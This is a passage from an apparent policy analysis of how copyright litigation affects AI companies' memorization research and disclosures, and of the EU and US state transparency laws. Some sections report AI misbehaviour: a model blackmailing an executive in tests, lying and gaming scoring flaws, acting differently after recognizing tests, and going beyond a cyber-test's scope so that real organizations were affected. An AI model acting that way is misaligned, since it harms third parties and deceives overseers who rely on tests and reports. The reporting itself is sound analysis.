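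That calculation assumes that the company has already lost on fair use, that all 10,000 novels qualify for statutory damages, and that the jury awards the maximum either way. A wilfulness finding permits a higher award but does not require one. Suppose instead that the company has a 40 percent chance of losing and that wilfulness would add $10,000 to the award for each novel. The same percentage point then costs $400,000:

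0.40 × 0.01 × 10,000 × $10,000 = $400,000

Awards and settlements can be far below the ceilings. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for about $3,000 a work. When many works are involved, the ceilings can add up to implausible totals. Rijo reports that the news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, which at $150,000 each would come to $1.62 trillion, more than the $1 trillion the publishers say OpenAI is worth. The law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, which could greatly reduce the number of awards.

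Wilfulness depends on what the company knew or ignored when it copied the books, so a later study of the finished model reveals little about it. The study becomes much more damaging to the company if the company reads it and then trains the next model on the same novels without changing anything. A document can also reduce the legal risk, for example by recording that the company bought every book and acted on the engineer's advice.

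### Outside researchers

Litigation also affects researchers who work for neither side. Cooper privately sent comments on the fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues in March 2026, before it became public. Cooper did not want to criticize the study openly, partly because its first author is a student, but decided to do so after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs asked about using it as evidence. By then Cooper had checked the criticisms with two senior colleagues and thought someone might file a lawsuit based partly on a misreading of the research.

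Cooper takes no side on fair use, but lawyers on both sides could use the critique. A defendant could cite its objections to five-word matches when asking a judge to exclude an expert under Rule 702, while a plaintiff could cite its acceptance that the longest passages are genuine extraction. Researchers normally settle such disagreements through replications and revised papers, which can take longer than a court's timetable allows.

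An independent paper is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove its findings. Lawyers usually present such a paper through an expert witness who relies on it or is questioned about it. If the court accepts the paper as a reliable authority, a lawyer can read passages to the jury but cannot submit it as an exhibit. Judges can block a subpoena that would force an outside researcher to give expert opinions without pay.

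An academic who co-writes a paper with a company's employees may be helping to write evidence against that company. When Hayes and colleagues wrote their paper, for example, most of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind. If the research was part of their jobs, someone suing Google could offer the paper as Google's own statement.

### Whether a company is safer not knowing

The main defense of discovery is that courts often have no other way to learn what a company knows. OpenAI publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug", and the publishers learned about Giraffe only because they could demand OpenAI's internal documents. If companies could withhold every damaging study, they could choose which facts about their models a court heard.

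That argument is strong, but discovery is a slow and expensive way to learn about a model. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before they requested sanctions. According to the Free Speech Center, the newspaper has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. Most novelists could not afford that on their own. Confidentiality orders and redactions also cover so much of what the publishers obtained that other developers still cannot learn from Giraffe's results.

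Avoiding the research also carries legal risk, because wilful blindness counts as wilful infringement in copyright law. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that never thought of testing for memorization would not fit that description, but a company might if it cancelled a planned test after its lawyers warned about the likely result, especially now that outside researchers have extracted whole books from other companies' models.

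A study can also save money by preventing infringement. Suppose that training on the novels was fair use and that the company is liable only for books its model recites to users. At the ordinary ceiling of $30,000 a work, a filter that blocks the 300 such books the company found would save up to $9 million. Blocking 400 would save up to $12 million, which equals the added risk of a wilfulness finding in the first calculation.

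A company that intends to act on the results usually has good reason to run the tests. It has less reason to let engineers write frankly about them, because a careless chat message can hurt the company in court without improving the filter.

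## What companies publish and what they leave out

A company that expects to defend its models in court has a reason to publish less about what those models retain from their training data. It is hard to establish whether any company has published less for that reason, because the public doesn't see the papers that lawyers block.

### The Atlantic's anonymous researchers

The most direct evidence is a short passage in an article on memorization that The Atlantic published on 9 January 2026. Several researchers told its reporter, Alex Reisner, that company lawyers had "censored and impeded" memorization research, but none would discuss an instance on the record because they feared retaliation.

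This is thin evidence. Reisner doesn't identify a company, a paper or a year, or say whether the researchers worked for the companies or only with them. "Impeded" could mean that a lawyer blocked a paper or only asked for a milder abstract. Several similar accounts are stronger evidence than one, but they may all describe the same case. None of the AI companies Reisner wrote about agreed to an interview, so readers have no reply to weigh against the claim.

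Reisner also takes a side, writing that research on how models reuse training text is primitive partly because companies want it to be. *The Fallacy of Compression*, a post on Matthew Sag's website, cites the article but disputes the comparison between training and file compression. Even if Reisner is wrong about how models work, he may have accurately reported what his sources told him.

Company researchers do publish on memorization, including Hayes and colleagues, most of whom were at Google. Such papers don't refute the anonymous researchers, because legal review could still have blocked others. Legal review can also change a paper without blocking it. In a footnote, Hayes and colleagues deny that models "contain" copies. The denial reads as if a lawyer had asked for it, but the researchers may well have written it unprompted.

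### What developers report about training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and describes the sources of the model's training data in one paragraph. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The paragraph doesn't mention books, although Anthropic had agreed a year earlier to settle a lawsuit over pirated ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary of the next card, which came out in November.

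The table compares the September card with documents that accompanied three models from 2025: OpenAI's system card for o3, Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, and DeepSeek's reports on R1 and on V3, the model it built R1 from.

| Model | Data sources | Filtering | Memorization tests | Training causes of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web pages, public and private datasets, text from other models | Removes duplicates and classifies text | None listed | Reviews reinforcement learning for cheating and lying |
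| o3 | Public web, partners' data, material from users and trainers | Reduces personal information and screens out harmful content | None | Calls for more research into why o3 makes more false claims |
| Gemini 2.5 | Web documents, code, images, audio, video | Removes duplicates and filters for quality | Average rates, exact and approximate | None traced to particular text |
| R1 and V3 | 14.8 trillion tokens, sources unnamed | Reduces redundancy | None | Links mixed-language answers to reinforcement learning |

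None of these documents says whether the training data included copyrighted books.

Google is the exception in publishing measurements of memorization. In its 2023 report on PaLM 2, it measured how often the model completed training passages word for word and compared the result with the original PaLM. It reported similar measurements for the Gemma models and for Gemini 2.5, whose report came two years after plaintiffs first sued Google over AI training. This suggests that lawsuits don't reliably stop companies from publishing this kind of research.

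Google reported that Gemini 2.5 memorizes less than its earlier models, but it publishes averages over large samples and names no works. An average can hide the few books that a model has memorized almost whole, as it would for Llama 3.1 70B. A legal department could accept publishing an average far more easily than a list of titles.

OpenAI used to take part in public research on extracting training data from models. Two of its researchers co-authored the 2020 paper, led by Carlini, that first showed that a large language model can output its training text. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-2, checked 1,800 candidate passages by hand and confirmed that 600 were memorized. By 2022 OpenAI was running Project Giraffe in private, and the results are still under seal. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 reports a regurgitation test, which o1 passed almost perfectly. But the test measured whether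 o1 refused requests to recite training text, not how much of that text its weights had memorized.

Anthropic's card has several pages on the tasks used in reinforcement learning, which Anthropic largely designed, but only a paragraph on the training data that came from other people's writing. The longer section describes signs that the model was thinking about how its answers would be graded, and cases where it lied or exploited flaws in the scoring. Those tasks are probably worth more to a competitor than a list of websites. Legal caution could explain the difference in coverage, but the safety team may also just have written about the data it works with.

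### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies. It covers 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of 13 companies discloses about its main model, as of May 2025. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores, and these challenges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

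Here is how many of the questions on five subjects some of the companies answered adequately:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its data (12 questions) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Size and make-up of the data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Computing power used in training (9) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Design of the model (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
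| Risks (5) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

OpenAI, Google and IBM prepared their own reports for the index. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not, so the team searched public documents for information about them with the help of an AI agent. This may have lowered the two companies' scores, because companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the drop isn't a clean measure of growing secrecy because the team also made the test harder, keeping only nine questions unchanged and writing 55 new ones. Participation is a better sign. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30 percent of the companies it approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the most open, published its training compute and energy use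 in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies may still share some of the information they no longer publish with regulators or other developers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that companies increasingly share information privately, while progress on public disclosure is uneven.

### Six explanations for the silence

Wan and colleagues write that copyright litigation discourages companies from being open about training data. That is a plausible guess, and the index doesn't test it. At least six explanations are available, and they predict different patterns:

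- Legal risk: silence should be deepest on named works and datasets, should grow after lawsuits begin, and should be lighter on subjects that no plaintiff can use.
- Competition: companies should be just as quiet about computing power and model design, which would help a rival but not a novelist.
- Security: companies should withhold whatever would help an attacker, such as how they protect their weights.
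- Privacy: personal data should stay secret, but not the size of the corpus or the names of datasets.
- Cost: facts that are cheap to publish should come out, and the richest companies should publish most.
- Low priority: gaps should turn up everywhere, including on harmless subjects.

Security is a weak explanation for what companies leave out. Eight of the 13 companies disclose how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues point out that these include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other things. Security could still explain why a company doesn't disclose exactly which weapons-related texts it filters out.

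Cost doesn't explain these omissions either. Every developer knows the size of its training corpus, but only five of the companies publish that number. Memorization tests are also inexpensive, as Ahmed and colleagues showed with their *Harry Potter* runs. Privacy is a good reason to withhold memorized phone numbers, but not an average memorization rate.

Competition explains much more of the secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI answered none of the nine questions about computing power. In June 2026, as *Behold Mythos!* noted, Anthropic kept the size and architecture of Claude Mythos 5 secret along with its training data and methods. Knowing a model's size wouldn't help a novelist suing over training data. Companies are as quiet about these subjects as about data, so lawsuits can't be the whole explanation and may not be the main one.

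Open-weight releases don't settle whether developers withhold details of their training data out of legal caution or to protect them from rivals. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Legal caution could explain this, but so could competition. A rival would need the recipe to train the next model, so it can still be valuable after the current model's weights are released. DeepSeek's better score on model design shows little about its openness, because anyone who has the weights can work out most of the design.

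The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba provide modest evidence against the legal explanation. They have been less exposed to American copyright suits than OpenAI or Google, yet each answered only two of the twelve questions about where its data came from.

IBM answered every question about data and was the only company to name its licensed sources. Its advertising warns business customers about "models trained on pirated data". A company that is confident in its sources can use that as a selling point, so IBM's openness is consistent with legal risk discouraging other companies from disclosing theirs. It is also consistent with business customers asking more questions than consumers do, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how much each company cares about transparency.

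Low priority is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it predicts gaps almost anywhere. One company told the index team that it was too busy to prepare a report. Some gaps also have nothing to do with copyright. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes one such gap in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from one audit, the model's internal state suggested that it had recognized a test and let that influence a real choice. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, which matters a good deal to anyone relying on the tests.

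Companies sometimes disclose details despite all of these reasons because the law requires it. In the summary of training content that EU law requires, Anthropic (2026) reports that it crawled the web for Claude Opus 5 between March 2024 and July 2026. The training summary in the Fable 5.1 card gives no crawling dates, and trade secrecy seems unlikely to explain the difference.

### Did the silence follow the lawsuits?

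OpenAI was withholding many details about its models before authors began suing it. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, hardware, training compute and construction of the dataset, citing competition and safety. Programmers had already sued over the coding assistant Copilot, but the first authors did not sue OpenAI until June. The company could have anticipated those suits, so the order of events doesn't rule out legal risk as a reason. But the timing, and the fact that the policy covered hardware as well as data, make it harder to attribute the policy to the suits themselves.

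Meta's disclosures fit the legal explanation better. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta listed its data sources with percentages and named Books3. Authors sued Meta over that dataset on 7 July, using the paper as evidence. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

This is the clearest case of a data disclosure becoming a liability and then disappearing, but it isn't conclusive about why the disclosure disappeared. Meta had probably settled the wording before the complaint, although it would have known about the June suit against OpenAI. Llama 2 was also the first version that Meta licensed for commercial use, which gave the company a new competitive reason to say less. The published papers can't show which reason mattered more, though Meta's internal drafts could.

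Google, by contrast, continued its memorization tests after the suits began. The three histories suggest that legal risk has more effect on whether companies name their sources than on whether they study memorization.

### What Anthropic published anyway

Anthropic published its explanation of Claude's blackmail in May 2026, while music publishers were suing it for copyright infringement. The explanation described how training text may have shaped a model's behaviour, even though plaintiffs were looking for statements about training text. Being sued therefore does not always stop a company from discussing the subject.

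This is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because blaming a whole genre carries little copyright risk. Anthropic has not published a list of the novels that Claude can recite, which would have tested its candour.

Anthropic's disclosures about harmful behaviour are better evidence, because they could help people who want to sue. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute had already reported the incident in August, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret, but it didn't have to publish its own study of what the incident revealed about its model.

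Anthropic also publishes unflattering results that nobody else had reported. The company writes in the September card that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, is "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. A plaintiff with a consumer-protection claim could quote that. Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* (2026) concludes only that it is "somewhat unlikely" that the company's training processes produced serious hidden misalignment.

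Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks can increase a company's liability, yet in the index Anthropic and OpenAI score well above average on risks and below average on data. Plaintiffs can cite either kind of disclosure in a complaint. The companies may disclose more about risks because customers, regulators and other researchers expect risk results from them but have mostly stopped expecting anything about data.

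### Meta's lawyers and research on young users

The best documented case of lawyers restricting research at a technology company concerns Meta's virtual-reality products, not language models. On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had limited what researchers could study and record about harm to children. Sattizahn said his team had learned that children in Germany were receiving sexual demands in virtual reality, and that Meta had told the researchers to erase the evidence. Meta said the allegations rested on selectively leaked documents, and that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people.

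In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ordered Meta to hand over communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers on studies of teenagers' mental health. She found that the lawyers had told the researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's potential liability. Privilege would normally protect such advice, but she applied the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. Both judges who considered OpenAI's messages about its deleted books refused to apply that exception. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and denied that anyone had destroyed findings. The ruling gave the District access to the evidence but did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

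The case makes the anonymous researchers' account more believable because it shows that lawyers at a large company can interfere with research findings for the reason those researchers suspected. Meta is also a defendant in copyright suits over its AI models. But the case concerns different research, probably different lawyers, and a different kind of harm, so it can't confirm that anyone suppressed a paper on memorization.

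Suppressing research on memorization would also be less effective than suppressing Meta's interviews with its young users. Only Meta had those interviews, so nobody else could replace them if it withheld them. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model for memorized books, and Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models from outside the companies. Companies have more control over research that needs the training data, such as tracing a behaviour to particular documents or measuring how often a model repeats text that outsiders don't know it was trained on.

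### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

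The case is a dispute about confidentiality, and outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Neither account mentions copyright or any lawsuit, so the case is not evidence that litigation suppresses research. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. If they are right, researchers there may now leave things out of their papers even before lawyers review them.

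## Laws that require disclosure

Five laws now require AI companies to disclose some of what they could previously keep private. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to describe their training data. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the developers of the most powerful models to report on safety. None requires a company to publish how much text its model has memorized or which training text led the model to behave badly.

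### The EU's public summary and confidential file

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that don't comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders exercise their rights, so its intended readers include possible plaintiffs.

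The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides one form for every company. Companies must name the large public datasets they used and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, list the websites that supplied the most data. Most companies must list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. They give the total amount of text only as a range, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For licensed data, they need to say only whether they have agreements with rights holders and for what kinds of content.

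A newspaper can check the list for its own domain. A novelist learns less, because the form does not require information about individual works and books rarely have their own domains. If the list included a pirate library, she could suspect that her books were used.

Article 53(1)(a) also requires developers to keep a technical file and give it to regulators on request. The file must cover where the data came from, how the developers selected and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Regulators have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the novelist can't get the file from them. If she sued in the United States, she could ask the company for its copy in discovery.

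### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) reproduces the current wording, which comes from a 2025 act of routine corrections to the state's codes. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected and first used the data, and whether it cleaned the data and why.

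Developers must also disclose whether the data includes anything under copyright. Copyright automatically protects nearly everything people have recently written on the web, so any developer of a general-purpose model has to answer yes, which doesn't help anyone find out which works it copied. What developers must disclose about cleaning the data could be more informative. A developer that removed text about weapons would have to say why, which would partly address O'Brien and colleagues' complaint that companies reveal little about their filtering.

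The summaries published so far are short. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies specific datasets, and expects other developers to model their summaries on these two. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). An OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis in 2018, but the summary doesn't disclose this. Another law firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, warns that a developer might try to comply with just a single list of sources. A developer that bought its data through a broker could then name the broker and leave out the data's owners.

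*Civil Code section 3111*, as published on Public.Law, contains no penalty and no rule on redaction. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the law through California's unfair competition statute. Under that statute, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, while private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the violation.

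| | EU public summary | EU technical file | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Datasets, main websites, other sources | Origin, selection and filtering of data; design and testing of the model | Twelve topics about its datasets |
| To whom | The public | Regulators, on request | The public |
| Detail | Fixed form, broad ranges | Much fuller | "High-level", with no definition |
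| Redaction | The form leaves out most trade secrets | None needed, since the file is confidential | No rule |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | $2,500 per violation, under another statute |
| Private plaintiffs | Can read and cite it | Can't get it from regulators | Can read and cite it, but have little scope to sue over it |

### Testing two objections in the xAI case

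Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

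On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI will win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Developers still have to comply while the appeal is pending.

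The trade-secret objection depends on how much detail the law requires, which xAI and California dispute. California's lawyers say the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified one secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for a list of datasets but much less so for the summaries companies have posted. xAI's own summary describes broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, that rivals already know about.

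If companies can comply by describing their datasets in broad groups, xAI loses no secrets, but a copyright owner or safety researcher learns almost nothing. If California can require companies to name their datasets, the law becomes useful, but xAI's objection becomes serious. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer how far the state's power to demand information extends. A legislature could avoid much of this conflict by asking for narrower information, such as a model's memorization rate. That rate gives a rival little help, and Google already publishes its own.

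On compelled speech, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a law that closely fits it. California says the summaries are factual disclosures about a product, which states have more freedom to require. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state needs a substantial reason and a law that reasonably serves it. Although the Knight Institute exists to defend free speech, its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the case for transparency, arguing that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

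According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges draw a similar line for AI, a state could more easily require companies to disclose a measured memorization rate than to explain why a model blackmailed someone, because the explanation would be closer to a judgement than a measurement of the company's own product. Anthropic's own researchers hedged when they explained why a model did this.

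### Three state laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, and can do so in a system card. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts that the three laws will work as a national standard because they are so similar.

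California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as a bill in January, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that this law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028.

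| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Framework, risk summaries | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| What the state receives | Serious incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Same, but incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the company | Same as New York |
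| Detail | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | How it "handles" them, "in detail" | As in California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Redaction | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
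| Private plaintiffs | Can cite what is public; only the Attorney General can seek penalties | Same; the law creates no private right to sue | Same as New York |

A company may not redact text because of the risk of a lawsuit. If it removes a trade secret, it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A plaintiff could request that text in discovery, and the company could not say it had routinely deleted it.

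All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a novelist or journalist cannot use such a request to get a report. The exemption does not make the company's own copy privileged, and the laws leave other legal duties and remedies in place.

The Illinois audits will give someone outside the company access to unredacted material for the first time under any of these laws. In the version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page, the auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and the company must have no financial interest in each other. The company may forbid copying and make the auditor read documents on its premises, but it must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor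 checks whether the company follows the rules and its own framework, but has no duty to test what the model retains from its training text.

### False statements about safety

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. They also forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Each law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

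As written, the bans cover more than published frameworks, so they could apply to a court filing. Suppose a company writes in its framework that its agents might escape human control and attack computer networks, and that it tests for this. One of its agents then causes $2 billion of damage in such an attack, and the company tells a court that nobody could have foreseen it. California's Attorney General could argue that the statement to the court is false. The company might reply that lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, that foreseeability is partly a legal question, or that legal protections for statements made in court cover its filing. The injured parties could quote the framework against the company without relying on the bans.

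Most conflicts between litigation positions and safety disclosures fall outside the bans because the states define catastrophic risk so narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires an incident to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by a model acting largely on its own, or a model escaping control. The claim that "models do not store copies" is unrelated to any of these. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable" concerns the death of one person, which is well below the law's threshold.

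Even a company that contradicted itself about a catastrophe might escape a penalty. The bans cover every developer above the computing threshold, but the penalties apply only to large ones. New York's law also expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else, such as a user, was responsible for the harm, but that provision doesn't protect a false account of what the developer knew.

The bans probably affect what companies publish more than what they argue in court. A company that exaggerates its safeguards in a framework risks a penalty. The law lists what the framework must cover, so the company can't avoid the subject, but it can describe its methods in terms too general to be false.

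### How a duty changes the incentive

When disclosure is voluntary, a company that names a dataset attracts attention that its competitors avoid, as Meta did by naming Books3. If ten developers had trained on Books3 and the law required all ten to name it, doing so would not single any of them out, and any company that left it out would be breaking the law.

But a duty to disclose only spreads the legal risk across companies. Plaintiffs could sue all ten, and none of the five laws stops them from using a mandatory disclosure as evidence. Companies therefore still have a reason to answer as vaguely as the law allows. A rule against using mandatory disclosures as evidence would address the problem directly, but it belongs with other protections for people and companies that disclose.

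Penalties also have to be large enough to outweigh the legal risk of disclosure. In the invented case about 10,000 novels, a document that made a finding of wilful infringement one percentage point more likely could add up to $12 million to the company's expected damages. Under AB 2013, even if a court counted a missing answer as 100 violations, the penalty would be $250,000. A court could also order the company to publish the answer, which would probably worry it more. The EU can impose much larger penalties, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual revenue.

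The wording of a disclosure requirement can also discourage research. If companies must publish the results of any memorization tests they run, the easiest way to comply is to run none. A requirement to run a specified test and publish the result doesn't have that effect. The three state laws are closer to the first kind of requirement, since large developers summarize the assessments they conducted under frameworks they wrote. The laws require each framework to cover certain subjects, but the company decides which tests to run.

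### What none of the laws requires

None of the five laws requires companies to report a memorization rate. California and the EU require disclosures about the data that went into a model, but not about how much of it the model can reproduce. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to preventing outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training text, but the code sets no test and doesn't require them to report a figure. The state safety laws exclude information from the definition of catastrophic risk if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form. That exclusion would usually cover a model that recites a published book, or even a published page about a dangerous chemical.

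Disclosures under these laws are slightly more relevant to the causes of unsafe behaviour. EU regulators can ask how a company filtered its data and looked for biases, and California requires companies to explain why they cleaned their data. A company can provide this information without testing whether the filtering changed how the model behaves.

Had SB 53 been in force when Anthropic first ran the tests in which Claude blackmailed an executive, the company could have complied without publishing its explanation of the behavior. Under the California law, extortion by a model can count as a catastrophic risk, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Blackmailing one executive would not meet that threshold. The law also requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls, but not when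 this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

New York could narrow the gap most easily, because its regulator can require more reporting or publication if it decides that this would "facilitate safety and transparency". The regulator could ask companies what they did to trace a serious failure to its cause in training. A rule about memorized novels would be harder to justify under a safety law, though one about memorized personal data or weapons instructions might be possible.

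### Proposals to identify copied works

In the US Congress, Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work to train a model. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had done so could ask a court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of her works that it had used, or records that identify them with certainty. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

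The subpoena would help a novelist who cannot afford years of discovery, because she could get it before suing. It would matter less in the current cases against OpenAI, which does not dispute, for its fair use motion, that it trained on at least one of the plaintiffs' books. The presumption would also give companies a reason to keep records, since a developer that had deleted its datasets might be unable to rebut it. But the presumption covers only copying, so the developer could still claim fair use, and the novelist would still not know how much of her book the model could reproduce.

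The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) is also meant to let copyright owners find out whether developers used their works. Legislators delayed it in July 2025. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2025) welcomed the delay because the foundation thought the bill threatened small developers. The concern is reasonable, because OpenAI can pay people to match requests against trillions of tokens, while a three-person company that builds on someone else's dataset may not know every book in it. A revenue threshold like the one in the state safety laws would deal with much of this problem, but it would also let some small companies copy unnoticed.

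### Vague answers and security risks

Critics can fairly say that lawyers remove the useful content from mandatory summaries. PYMNTS notes that AB 2013 does not define how much detail is required or explain how to separate an adequate answer from a trade secret. The EU's form shows that a legislature can do better, because a list of domains is harder to make vague than a description of "publicly available information". Results from a memorization test would be even harder to make vague if the rule specified the method and required results for individual books as well as an average.

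Security is a good reason to withhold some details. Someone who knows which websites a developer crawls could plant text there to influence the next model. A detailed account of how a company filters out weapons research might show an attacker what to look for, and a list of memorized phone numbers would help people extract them. The state laws already allow redactions for cybersecurity and public safety. Reporting that a model can reproduce 40 percent of a particular novel creates none of these dangers. The main risk is that readers would try to get the book for free, and outside researchers have already published such figures for several bestsellers.

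## Safe harbours and protected reporting

A company that tests how much of a novel its model can reproduce may be creating evidence that the novelist could use against it in court. Pilots, hospitals and network engineers faced this problem before AI companies did. They learn of failures that could be used against them, and Congress and federal agencies have tried to get them to report those failures by limiting the legal consequences.

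### Four kinds of protection

A safe harbour protects a party from specified legal consequences if the party meets stated conditions. The term covers several arrangements, some of which are far worse for injured people than others.

| Design | What it does | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from liability | Blocks a claim if the company met the conditions | Companies, including careless ones that qualify | Injured people, who bear their own losses |
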